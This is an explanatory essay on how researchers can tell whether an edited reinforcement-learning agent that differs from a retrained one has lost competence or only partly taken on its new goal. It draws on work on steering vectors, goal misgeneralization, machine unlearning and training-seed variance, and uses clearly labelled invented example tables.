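# Telling capability loss from goal change when an edited agent differs from a retrained one

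## What is compared, and what could a difference mean?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated robot, and after each step receives a number called the reward, which its designers set high when things go as they want. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

Designers usually give a trained agent a new goal by retraining it with a different reward. They can also directly change some of the numbers in the agent's neural network, hoping to redirect its existing skills toward the new goal. To find out whether such an edit worked, researchers compare the edited agent with one trained on the new goal. If the two behave differently, the edit may have failed to install the new goal, or it may have installed the goal well enough but made the agent worse at pursuing any goal.

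### Policies, returns and edits

In a hypothetical example, an agent moves around a small grid with a red door and a blue door. Its designers trained it to reach the red door, but now they want it to go to the blue one.

At each step the agent observes the grid and moves one square. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into moves, though OpenAI's introductory *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* notes that people often use the word for the agent itself. The rule may involve chance, such as moving up with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3. An episode is one run, from the starting square until the agent reaches a door or time runs out, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it. The *objective* is what the agent is rewarded for. If the old objective gives 1 for reaching the red door and the new one gives 1 for reaching the blue door, each episode has two returns,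 one under each objective, so a return is meaningful only when the objective is stated. Because chance affects the return, researchers average over many episodes to estimate the expected return. Under the blue-door objective, that average is the share of episodes that end at the blue door.

The policy of a modern agent is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets the network's *weights*, which then stay fixed. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, which it computes afresh for every observation. An editor can change either the weights or the activations.

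Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give a good example of an activation edit in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their network moved a mouse through mazes that contained a piece of cheese, and they had found eleven sets of activations that tracked the cheese's location. They then set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a large positive value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation, though some parts were much harder to send it to than others.

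More commonly, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the activations at some layer while the network runs. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the vector, the network continues with *h* + α*v* in place of *h*, where the coefficient α is the *edit strength*. One widely used method, contrastive activation addition, builds *v* by averaging the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) describes this method alongside a weight edit of similar form, the task vector. To make a task vector, researchers train a copy of the agent further on the new objective and subtract the old weights from the new ones. They then multiply the difference by α and add it to the original agent's weights. At α = 1 the result is the retrained agent,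 so weight editing and retraining are less distinct than their names suggest.

Retraining can start from random weights, or it can continue from the original agent with the new reward, which is called fine-tuning. Both methods search for weights that earn a high return under the new objective, and neither requires knowing where the network represents the goal. An edit built by hand skips that search and relies on someone's understanding of the network.

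### Where the idea of redirecting an agent comes from

Much of this work draws its hope from *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), which argued that researchers with very good interpretability tools (tools for reading what a network computes) could use them to align an AI system directly. Wentworth called the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the system contains an internal concept of whatever its makers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the system contains a general-purpose search process, which can take any target and work out how to reach it. Researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search.

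If that worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, which is that training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it. Wentworth acknowledged that somebody would still have to choose the right target, would probably have to write it in the network's internal vocabulary, and might have to repeat the operation as training continued. He also thought the method was too fragile to try on a superintelligence.

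The second assumption drew the sharpest objections, and they bear directly on edited agents. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader pointed out that efficient search relies on heuristics, shortcuts for telling which options look promising, and that good heuristics are often specific to one goal. Another reader gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. If its goal were to maximise the number of pawns it ever has on the board, its heuristics for finding winning moves and its table of solved endgames would be no use. Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for itself by dropping constraints. For example, a maze solver that ignores the walls can use the straight-line distance to the target as a guide, whichever square the target is.

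Which side is right will vary from network to network. If the objectors are right about a given agent, an edit could redirect the agent fully to the new goal without breaking anything, and the agent could still be worse at reaching that goal than one trained for it, because all the shortcuts it learned lead to the old goal.

One reason to want a retrained agent as a check is that a success rate is hard to interpret alone. An edited agent that reaches the blue door in 58% of episodes might be doing badly, or it might be doing about as well as any agent of its kind could, if many of the levels are hard. In a small grid, one can compute the best possible policy and compare the agent against it, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did with a standard path-finding algorithm in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Nobody can compute that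 policy in richer environments, so a retrained agent with the same kind of network serves as the comparison instead. Its mistakes are those such a network makes even when it has had every chance to learn the goal.

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025), which was inspired by Wentworth's proposal, applies this check. The experimenter took an agent that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, and fine-tuned copies of it on narrow rewards, such as one given only for killing cows. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the most-changed weights, out of 5 million, from a fine-tuned agent into the original was enough to match the fine-tuned agent's return. Without that return as a benchmark, the experimenter could not have judged whether the edit had worked as well as could be expected.

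### Two edits with the same score

Suppose the designers in the two-door example try two edits, Edit A and Edit B, and also retrain an agent to seek the blue door. They run each agent on the same levels and record whether each episode ends at the blue door, at the red door, or at neither before time runs out. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the choices of real maze agents in the same format, with 100 episodes for each pair of objects and a limit of 200 steps per episode.

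The designers run a second set of levels, in which both doors stand at the end of one corridor and reaching the end counts as success. These are *neutral tasks* because an agent whose goal is the red door should take the same path as one whose goal is the blue door. The numbers below are invented and are percentages of episodes.

| Agent | Blue door | Red door | Neither | Success on neutral levels |
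|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Original | 3 | 93 | 4 | – |
| Retrained | 90 | 4 | 6 | 92 |
| Edit A | 58 | 12 | 30 | 70 |
| Edit B | 58 | 36 | 6 | 91 |

Under the blue-door objective, each edited agent reaches the blue door in 58% of episodes, 32 percentage points below the retrained agent. Judged by return alone, the edits are equally good.

Both edited agents score 32 points below the retrained agent, but they fail in different ways. Edit A loses 24 of those points to episodes in which it reaches neither door and 8 to the red door. It also fails in 30% of the neutral levels, where a preference for the wrong door can't explain the failure. Edit B loses all 32 points to the red door. It fails to reach a door no more often than the retrained agent does, and it performs just as well in the neutral levels. The natural reading is that Edit A made the agent worse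 at navigating, while Edit B preserved that ability but left the agent still seeking, in about a third of episodes, the door it was originally trained to reach.

How much the distinction matters depends on the objective. Suppose the red door were harmful and the designers set a penalty of 1 for reaching it. The average return would then be 0.86 for the retrained agent, 0.46 for Edit A and 0.22 for Edit B, so the tie would disappear. The original agent, which reaches the red door by far the most reliably, would score −0.90, while an agent moving at random would score 0.

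### Capability failure and the wrong goal

Some years ago, researchers distinguished capability loss from goal change while studying how trained agents behave in situations unlike those they trained in. Their experiments changed the environment rather than the network. Here the network is edited while the environment stays the same, but the same two kinds of failure apply.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both a capability failure and a goal failure in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters turned its view of the world upside down, its capabilities failed, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that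 bot around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. It had kept its capabilities but used them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Its return was lower than the 0 or 1 that random actions would usually have earned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already counted the two failures separately in a platform game, using an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as a goal failure if it missed a relocated coin and ran on to the end of the level. They also gave a formal criterion that compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first is the probability that a reward-seeking agent would produce the path, averaged over the rewards it might be seeking. The second is the probability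 that a policy that wasn't optimising anything would produce it. If the first is higher and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, the agent is pursuing some other goal.

Shah and colleagues add a requirement that the agent be *capable* of the intended task in the new setting, and they count it as capable if a little tuning would make it good at the task. This definition fits edited agents awkwardly, because switching off a steering vector that has wrecked an agent's navigation restores the navigation immediately, so by the tuning standard the agent never lost the capability. A narrower notion, *competence*, is more useful for judging an edit. It means how well the agent achieves outcomes when it is aiming at them, with the edit in place.

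It matters which failure an edited agent has because the remedies differ. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain this with an agent that plans using two learned parts. One predicts what each action will lead to, and the other scores the predicted results. Improving the predictor should cure incompetence. But if the scorer is biased towards the wrong thing, a better predictor only makes the agent pursue the wrong thing more effectively. In the two-door example, Edit A probably needs to be gentler, or to be followed by practice that repairs the damage. Navigation practice would not fix Edit B, because its agent already navigates well, and might get the agent to the red door faster. Edit B needs to shift the goal further.

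Behaviour alone can make limited capability look like a different goal. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model on grid mazes and found that it chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, though its instructions to reach the goal square never changed. Someone who saw only the results on the hardest grids might have doubted that it was trying to reach the square.

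Checking whether an agent fails in the same way each time also doesn't settle whether it has lost a capability or changed its goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of large language models into bias, the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that doesn't. It interprets bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and variance as incoherence, and finds that variance made up more of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. This is a sensible way to measure consistency, but it goes too far as a measure of goals, because an agent can fail consistently without pursuing any goal. For example, Shah's sphere-visiting agent got stuck in one place near the top of the map, but nobody would say that being there was its goal.

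### What a divergence can mean

A *divergence* is any measured difference in behaviour between the edited agent and the retrained agent on the same tasks. Damaged competence is the explanation that best fits Edit A. The agent aims at the blue door but reaches it less often, either because the edit disturbed something it needs for walking or because its shortcuts suit the old goal. The neutral levels would reveal the first problem, a general loss of skill, but could easily miss the second, because the old shortcuts still work in a corridor that leads to both doors.

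Edit B looks more like a partly installed goal. The agent may waver between the two doors, or it may reliably seek one door in some levels and the other door elsewhere. Mini's maze network behaved in the second way before any edit. It went for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner where the cheese used to be in others, and three distances measured in the maze predicted which it would go for with 82% accuracy, against 71% for always guessing the cheese. An edit can also fail to install any of the goal. Poupart and colleagues tried to make a grid agent prefer the upper of two routes. It took that route with probability 0.43 before any edit, 0.41 with a contrastive steering vector and 0.86 after fine-tuning. The steered agent's paths were no longer than before, so the steering had neither impaired its navigation nor changed its preference.

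The edit may also have installed a third goal that nobody intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to pursue the color, though a person might have expected it to learn the shape. An edit meant to make an agent seek the blue door could just as easily make it seek anything blue. Such an agent might walk straight to a blue patch of wall and stand there until time ran out. The designers would record that run as "neither" in the two-door table, just as they would if the agent had got lost. Some of Edit A's 30% could be runs like this, and the designers would have to check the agent's paths to find out.

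A good edit will also differ from the retrained agent if the retrained agent is a bad reference. Retraining may have been too brief, or the agent may have kept some of its old goal. Brown and Young found that values their agents learned in a first round of training persisted after a second round with a different target.

Several of these causes can hold at once. Edit A ends at the red door in 12% of episodes, against the retrained agent's 4%. That might be a remnant of the old goal on top of clumsiness, or clumsiness alone, since even random moves hit the red door 10% of the time. The causes are even harder to separate outside toy grids, because a wrong goal can itself produce what looks like incompetence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a medical system that learned from its training images to treat a ruler as a sign of a malignant tumour.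 It predicts malignancy badly on more varied images, and that error rate could be described as the result of either a wrong target or a lack of skill.

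## Is a retrained agent a fair reference?

A retrained agent's behaviour comes from training on the new objective, so it contains no editing mistakes. But the agent is only one sample of what that training can produce, since two runs rarely give the same agent. It may also have learned to pursue something other than the new objective. Designers need to know how far they can trust the retrained agent before they blame the edit for a divergence.

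### The precedent of machine unlearning

Researchers in machine unlearning have the most experience with this kind of comparison. They try to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model, for instance because a user has asked a company to delete their photographs. The sure way is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, which *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) describes as the gold standard. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so most unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead, with the aim of bringing it close to the retrained one.

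Researchers usually start with two scores to see how close they came. Forget accuracy is the share of the deleted examples that the model still classifies correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the examples that stay. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, consider the case where the deleted examples are a random sample. A model retrained without them has never seen them, so it should classify them about as well as any other new example of the same kind. They explain that good unlearning therefore shouldn't push forget accuracy as low as possible in this case.

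They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and deleted 5,000 of its 50,000 training images at random. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Model | Forget | Retain | Test (new images) | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 94.75 | 100.00 | 94.35 | 0.13 |
| Further training on the remaining data | 99.74 | 99.84 | 93.82 | 3.98 |
| SalUn | 99.10 | 99.93 | 94.16 | 2.30 |
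| Gradient ascent | 20.02 | 20.35 | 20.39 | 64.79 |

The average discrepancy combines a model's distances from the retrained model on the three accuracies and on a privacy score, which comes from trying to tell which images the model trained on. The figure for the retrained models isn't quite zero, presumably because it averages over three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

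Gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse on the deleted images, wrecked the classifier, cutting retain and test accuracy to about 20%, yet it would win easily if methods were judged by forget accuracy alone. SalUn, which updates only the weights that matter most for the deleted images, kept the model's skill almost intact, but its forget accuracy was still about 4 points too high. Gradient ascent failed as Edit A did, but far worse. SalUn's result looks more like Edit B, where the skill survived along with some of what the edit should have removed. Without the retrained model, nobody would have known that the right forget accuracy was about 95%.

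Researchers can also measure distance to the retrained model inside the network. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested 23 unlearning methods on 11 metrics, including the distance between the two sets of weights, and concluded that no single metric was enough. Weight distance is probably the least informative for judging an edit, because networks with very different weights can behave alike. Kim and colleagues compared internal representations after removing 100 of the 1,000 classes in a large image collection. Some unlearned models came close to the retrained model's accuracy, but all of them had representations more like the original model's than the retrained model's.

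That is a problem for privacy, since the deleted information may still be extractable. It matters less for a change of goal. A steering vector is supposed to leave most of the agent's skills alone, so a successfully edited agent should resemble the original internally. The closest parallel in unlearning is *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), which leaves the weights unchanged and transforms the activations just before the output. The paper also treats the retrained model as the gold standard.

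### An objection from reinforcement learning

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, wanted agents to forget a whole environment, such as the layout of somebody's home. They found that the usual reference, an agent retrained from scratch on all the other environments, did almost as well in the missing environment as an agent that had trained there, because it had learned elsewhere to avoid obstacles and head quickly for the target. They had defined forgetting an environment as performing worse in it, so they decided that plain retraining was "not a desirable criterion".

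As a replacement, they built a reference agent that trains on experience from every environment but with the loss reversed for the one it should forget, so training lowers the agent's reward in that environment and raises it in the others. They also measured reward and the number of steps to the target before and after unlearning. In one grid world, an unlearning method raised the average number of steps in the environment to be forgotten from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered the reward from −44 to −273.5, with little change in the other environments. They also ran a test called environment inference, which uses a search algorithm to reconstruct the environment from the agent's behaviour and checks how much of the reconstruction is correct.

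Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that a network can do well on things it never trained on. Wu and colleagues treat this as how successful deletion should look. Ye and colleagues wanted to hide the environment from anyone watching the agent, so they changed the target. That aim is legitimate, but under their definition damage counts as success, and only the scores in the other environments show whether the damage has spread.

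Designers who edit an agent's goals should retrain the reference agent on the objective they want. An agent retrained without the old reward has no reason to seek the red door, but it also has little reason to avoid it, beyond losing the chance to reach the blue one. If the designers want the edited agent to avoid the red door, the reference agent's reward needs to include a penalty for it. Otherwise they will be comparing the edited agent with one trained for a different objective.

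### How a reference can mislead

Even an agent retrained with the right reward may have learned to pursue a proxy that correlated with the reward in training, so the reference itself can show goal misgeneralization. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained to reach one object also tended to pursue other objects that shared its features, and shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent retrained to find a blue cross might therefore pursue crosses of any colour. Given a choice between a red cross and a blue ring, it would go to the cross, while an edited agent that had learned to pursue blue objects would go to the ring. Neither would have the intended goal, but if we treated the retrained agent as correct, we would find a fault only in the edited one. If the edited agent had also learned to pursue crosses, the two would behave identically and we would miss the fault in both.

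Brown and Young's two-object tests can expose such proxies. They used each agent's choices across 276 pairs to score every object, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held out from the fitting. The preferences were therefore consistent enough to be worth measuring, even for objects the agent had never encountered in training.

Extra practice is a less obvious problem. Brown and Young trained their agents for 3 million steps per stage, so an agent that had been through two stages had spent twice as long in mazes as one that had been through a single stage. Some of a fine-tuned agent's advantage over an edited one could be better walking. In the two-door example this is a small worry, because the original agent already reached its own door in 93% of episodes. But suppose it had managed only 72%, and about the same on the neutral levels. Edit A's 70% on those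 levels would then reflect almost no damage, although it would still be 22 points below the retrained agent. A cheap control is to train a copy of the original agent for the same number of extra steps on the *old* objective and see how much it improves. The designers can then apply the edit to that copy, which has had as much practice as the reference. (Weakening the reference until the two agents are equally competent is another option.)

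The starting weights matter too. Brown and Young found that when two successive goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's attachment to that feature, and the agent came to value the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences considerably. For the red and blue doors, the shared feature is being a door. If the designers fine-tuned the original agent on levels that contained only a blue door, it could collect the full reward by going to any door, and it might learn very little about colour. An agent trained from scratch on those levels could take the same shortcut, but it wouldn't start with a habit of going to doors.

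Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found that training history also affects how well a direct change works. They fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used identical procedures to unlearn the dataset that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In a small Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 when the refusal data had come first in training, but by only 0.18 when they had come last. The geometric mean probability of a refusal therefore fell by a factor of more than 2,000 in the first case and by about a sixth in the second. The side effects on mathematical ability also varied with the order.

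Their theoretical argument uses linear models. Take two models that trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, and let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights. After *t* steps of gradient ascent on the same examples, the difference is

Δₜ = (*I* + *M*)ᵗ Δ₀,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *M* depends only on those examples and the step size. Multiplying by *I* + *M* enlarges the part of the difference that lies in directions the examples cover. If each step enlarged it by 10%, it would be 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. Two models that keep moving apart can't both end up next to the same retrained model.

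The theorem covers only methods that use the data to be forgotten and nothing else, so it has little direct bearing on steering vectors. A steering vector might preserve the differences between two original agents rather than enlarge them. Even then, agents with different histories would not all converge to the same reference.

An agent retrained from scratch has never sought the red door, so it is the better check on whether an edit has removed the old goal. A fine-tuned agent starts from the same agent as the edited one, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between them to the edit. However, fine-tuning can leave part of the old goal in place, and an edit that left the same part would match the reference. It is therefore better to train both kinds of reference when possible.

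### How much agents vary between runs

Training also varies from run to run, which is a separate problem from those above. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that independent runs of one algorithm can earn similar returns and still behave differently. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports policies trained with two different rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithfulness, using three seeds each. On one measure of behaviour, the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The two averages differ by about 0.06, but the accuracy runs alone span 0.18, so with only one run per reward, either reward could have scored higher.

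Edited agents also vary, possibly more than retrained ones. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers that differed only in their seed and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. The results usually depended more on the original model than on randomness in the unlearning, and the retrained models usually varied less than the unlearned ones. In one set of tests, a method with no randomness of its own had an average variance in forget accuracy of 455 (a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points), all of it due to differences between the original models. Running that method ten times on a single model would have given identical results and made it look perfectly reliable.

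A steering vector computed from a fixed set of examples is also deterministic, so testing it on only one original agent is risky, however many episodes the test includes. *SUPREME* (2026) compares image-unlearning methods over ten seeds and reports even larger variation. The gap in forget accuracy between an unlearned model and its retrained counterpart had a standard deviation of up to 38 points.

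### Comparing an edit with several references

The obvious remedy is to use a group of retrained agents as the reference. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) does this for unlearning, comparing the spread of outputs from 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned ones on each example. Few people will train 100 reinforcement learning agents to check one edit, but the same approach works with fewer.

The designers would start with several original agents trained from different seeds. They would edit one copy of each and fine-tune another, so that each edited agent has a fine-tuned partner with the same starting weights. They would also train a separate group from scratch. The fine-tuned agents and the copies that continue training on the old objective should all get the same number of extra steps. The agents trained from scratch need a budget comparable to the original agent's training plus those extra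 steps.

Next they would test every retrained agent for proxy goals, using pairs of objects that separate colour from shape, and set aside the agents that fail. They should do this before looking at the edited agents' results, because anyone who has seen those results will be tempted to discard references that disagree with the edit. If most of the retrained agents fail, the training levels need changing, because the reward as it stands doesn't reliably teach the intended goal.

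Then comes the spread among the references that remain. Hussing and colleagues define it as

*V* = the average of *D*(πᵢ(*s*), πⱼ(*s*)),

where πᵢ(*s*) and πⱼ(*s*) are the probabilities that two independently trained agents give to each move after observation *s*, and *D* is some measure of the difference between them. The average runs over pairs of agents and over the observations that trained agents actually encounter. Putting the edited agent in place of one member of each pair gives its distance from the references. It counts as divergent only if that distance is clearly larger than the references' distances from one another.

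This measure averages over the retrained agents' observations, so it would miss what an edited agent may do in places the retrained agents never visit. The designers should also start every agent from the same squares on the same levels and compare how the episodes end.

Suppose they train four more agents to seek the blue door, and the five reach it in 90, 84, 92, 87 and 81% of episodes. Edits A and B, at 58%, are still far below all five. A third edit at 83% would look 7 points worse than the first retrained agent alone, but it falls within the range of the five. Each percentage also has sampling error, which a confidence interval would show.

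With only five references, an edited agent that was like them would still have a one in six chance of being the furthest from the rest of the group. Nineteen references would lower that chance to one in twenty.

When the budget is limited, Lanyon and colleagues' analysis helps to decide how to spend it. If there are *I* original agents and *J* edits of each, the variance of the average result is

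(σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ / *J*) / *I*,

where σ²ₜ is the variance due to the original agent's training and σ²ₑ the variance due to randomness in the edit. Extra edits shrink only the second term, while extra original agents shrink both. Editing is much cheaper than training, though, so some repetition can pay off. If the two variances are equal and training costs 100 times as much as making and testing an edit, the best choice is ten edits per original agent. If the edit is deterministic, it is one.

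The designers should also make sure that every agent receives its observations in the same form as in training. Wu and colleagues found that an image classifier scored 57.59% with the preprocessing used in its training and 12.28% without it. In an edited agent, a mistake like that would look like a loss of capability.

If the retrained agents vary widely, an edited agent can fall within their range without showing that the edit worked. Had the retrained agents reached the blue door in anywhere from 50 to 92% of episodes, Edits A and B would both have fallen inside the range, and the designers could not have used it to judge either one. Changing the training method can sometimes narrow the range. Hussing and colleagues kept their agents' actions more random wherever the agents' estimates of future reward were uncertain. This reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude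 on 18 simulated control tasks without sacrificing performance, though training took somewhat more experience. The designers would then have to train the original agents in the same way, or the training method would become one more difference between the edited agent and its reference.

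## How does an internal edit damage competence?

If the retrained agents agree closely with one another, and the edited agent does worse than all of them on neutral levels as well as on its new goal, the edit has probably damaged something the agent needs for any goal. It may have pushed activations outside the range that later layers can handle, or changed a feature that the agent also uses for other things. Small errors may also build up because the edit acts at every step. Most of the measurements below come from language models, which researchers have steered far more often than game-playing agents, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in an agent than of how severe the damage would be.

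### Activations outside the training range

Each layer of a network learns to work with the activations that earlier layers produce, which fill only a small part of the space of possible activations. If an edit adds a large vector, the next layer may receive a combination that never occurred in training and that it therefore never learned to handle.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this idea into a quantitative model. They begin by putting steering vectors and weight edits in a common form. A layer multiplies its input *h* by weights *W* and adds a fixed list of numbers *b*, and an edit of strength *m* changes its output to

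(*W* + *m*Δ*W*)*h* + (*b* + *m*Δ*b*).

A steering vector changes only *b*, while fine-tuning usually changes *W* as well. Either way, the next layer receives its usual activations plus *m* times some change.

They then separate an edit's effect on the model's leanings from its effect on the model's skill. For each prompt, they take a matched pair of answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and find the probability the model gives each. The ratio of these probabilities measures *preference*. Their sum measures *utility*, the chance that the model produces a proper review of either sort. Preference corresponds to an agent's goal and utility to its competence, so the designers of the two-door agent are trying to make nearly the same separation. The utility measure is rough for long answers, because a model that wrote a different but equally good review would score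 lower.

To explain the damage, Xu and colleagues assume that the activations lie close to a low-dimensional surface, the *activation manifold*, whenever the model is handling its input well. They also assume that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further it lies from this surface, and that this accounts for most of the lost capability. They call the reliability *validity*, a number between 0 and 1. Its average at a positive edit strength *m* is

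*D*(*m*) = [1 + (*m* − *m*₊)² / *L*]^(−*p*).

*m*₊ is the strength at which the edited activation lies on the surface. *L* sets how far the edit can go beyond that before validity drops, and *p* sets how quickly it drops. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The log-odds of utility are β*D*(*m*) + *c*, where β and *c* are also constants.

The table shows example values calculated with invented constants (*m*₊ = 0, *L* = 4, *p* = 1, β = 4 and *c* = −1). In the model, preference shifts in proportion to *m* × *D*(*m*), not counting any initial preference.

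| Edit strength *m* | Validity *D* | Utility | *m* × *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 45% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 32% | 0.47 |

Raising the edit's strength from 0 to 1 lowers utility by 5 points, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by another 17. Utility eventually levels off at 27%. The shift in preference peaks at a strength of 2, and beyond that a stronger edit weakens both the new goal and the agent's competence. Designers whose edited agent still goes to the red door might turn the strength up, but past the peak that would make both problems worse.

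Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to two language models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Utility was highest near zero strength, then declined and levelled off. The shape was much the same for steering vectors and weight edits, and the fits typically explained more than 97% of the variation in utility. However, a curve with eight adjustable constants can match most smooth humps, and the fit uses edit strength, not a measured distance from a surface. The results are therefore much better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation.

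A task vector is a special case because it reproduces the retrained agent at α = 1. Competence should therefore be good there, even if it drops at values of α between 0 and 1.

### When unusual activations do harm

Validity in this model depends only on distance from the manifold, which can't be quite right, because some large changes have no effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied when a departure from the natural range matters. They measured the straight-line distance between each natural activation and its altered counterpart, and the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of points into the other if both were piles of earth. For a baseline, they compared the natural activations with themselves. All three methods they tested exceeded this baseline, including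 one that adds the difference between two averages, as contrastive activation addition does.

An edit can move activations outside their natural range even when each coordinate, taken alone, has a value that occurs naturally. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point 1.41*r* from the centre, which is outside the disc.

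A change to a layer's activations *h* is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. If the next layer's weights *W* map a vector *v* to zero, then *W*(*h* + *v*) equals *Wh*, so adding *v* changes nothing downstream, however long *v* is. A change can also be harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a number and the edit changes only its size.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. They built a tiny network with a unit that was inactive for every natural input of two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input changed the network's answer to A, as intended, but for one of the two B inputs it did so only through the inactive unit. In an extended version of the network, the same edit looked fine until an unrelated input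 rose above 0.75, when the answer switched to a third class. Without the edit, the answer would not have switched until that input reached 1. They call this a dormant behavioural change. An edited agent with such a change could pass every neutral level its designers thought of and then fail in a level with, say, a new kind of floor.

Grant and colleagues want to know whether an intervention reveals how a network normally works, so a hidden pathway counts against the intervention even when the answer is right. An effect can therefore be "pernicious" in their sense without damaging competence. Designers who only want the agent to reach the blue door could accept an unnatural pathway if it were reliable, but it may not be, because training had no opportunity to correct it.

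Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell the two kinds of divergence apart. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested some candidate detectors by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which successful interventions had depended on them. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success that depended on a hidden pathway above a genuine one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

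Two measures of distance from natural activations at the site of the edit scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and never above 0.62 on any task. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than the others, perhaps because the pathway let a small change alter the decision. Liu and Chen did much better with a test further downstream, in which they forced later neurons back into the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version recovered part of the loss, but did no better than chance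 on one model's pronoun task.

Hidden pathways seem to be uncommon in unmodified models. For standard interventions on these models, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. But the same check would have missed nearly all pathways made of unusual combinations, so the result is evidence only against pathways that rely on neurons outside their usual range.

Designers therefore shouldn't judge whether an edit is safe by how typical the edited activations look. They could borrow Liu and Chen's method and run the agent on neutral levels while holding neurons in later layers within their normal range. If the agent navigated better, out-of-range activity would be a likely cause of the damage, although later layers can also compensate for this constraint.

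### Features with more than one use

An edit can also do damage while every activation stays in a familiar range, if it changes something the agent uses for more than its goal. One reason is that features can overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of these features must overlap, and reading one picks up a little of the others.

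Suppose the two-door agent represents "the blue door is the target" along one direction and "wall ahead" along another, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2. A steering vector of length 5 along the target direction then also adds 1 to the agent's "wall ahead" reading. If a real wall produces a reading of about 1, the agent will turn away even when there is no wall.

Overlap between features normally does little harm because most features are absent most of the time, which keeps the interference rare and small enough for later layers to suppress. A constant steering vector causes interference at every step, and this interference can be too large to suppress because the vector can be much larger than the feature ever was in training.

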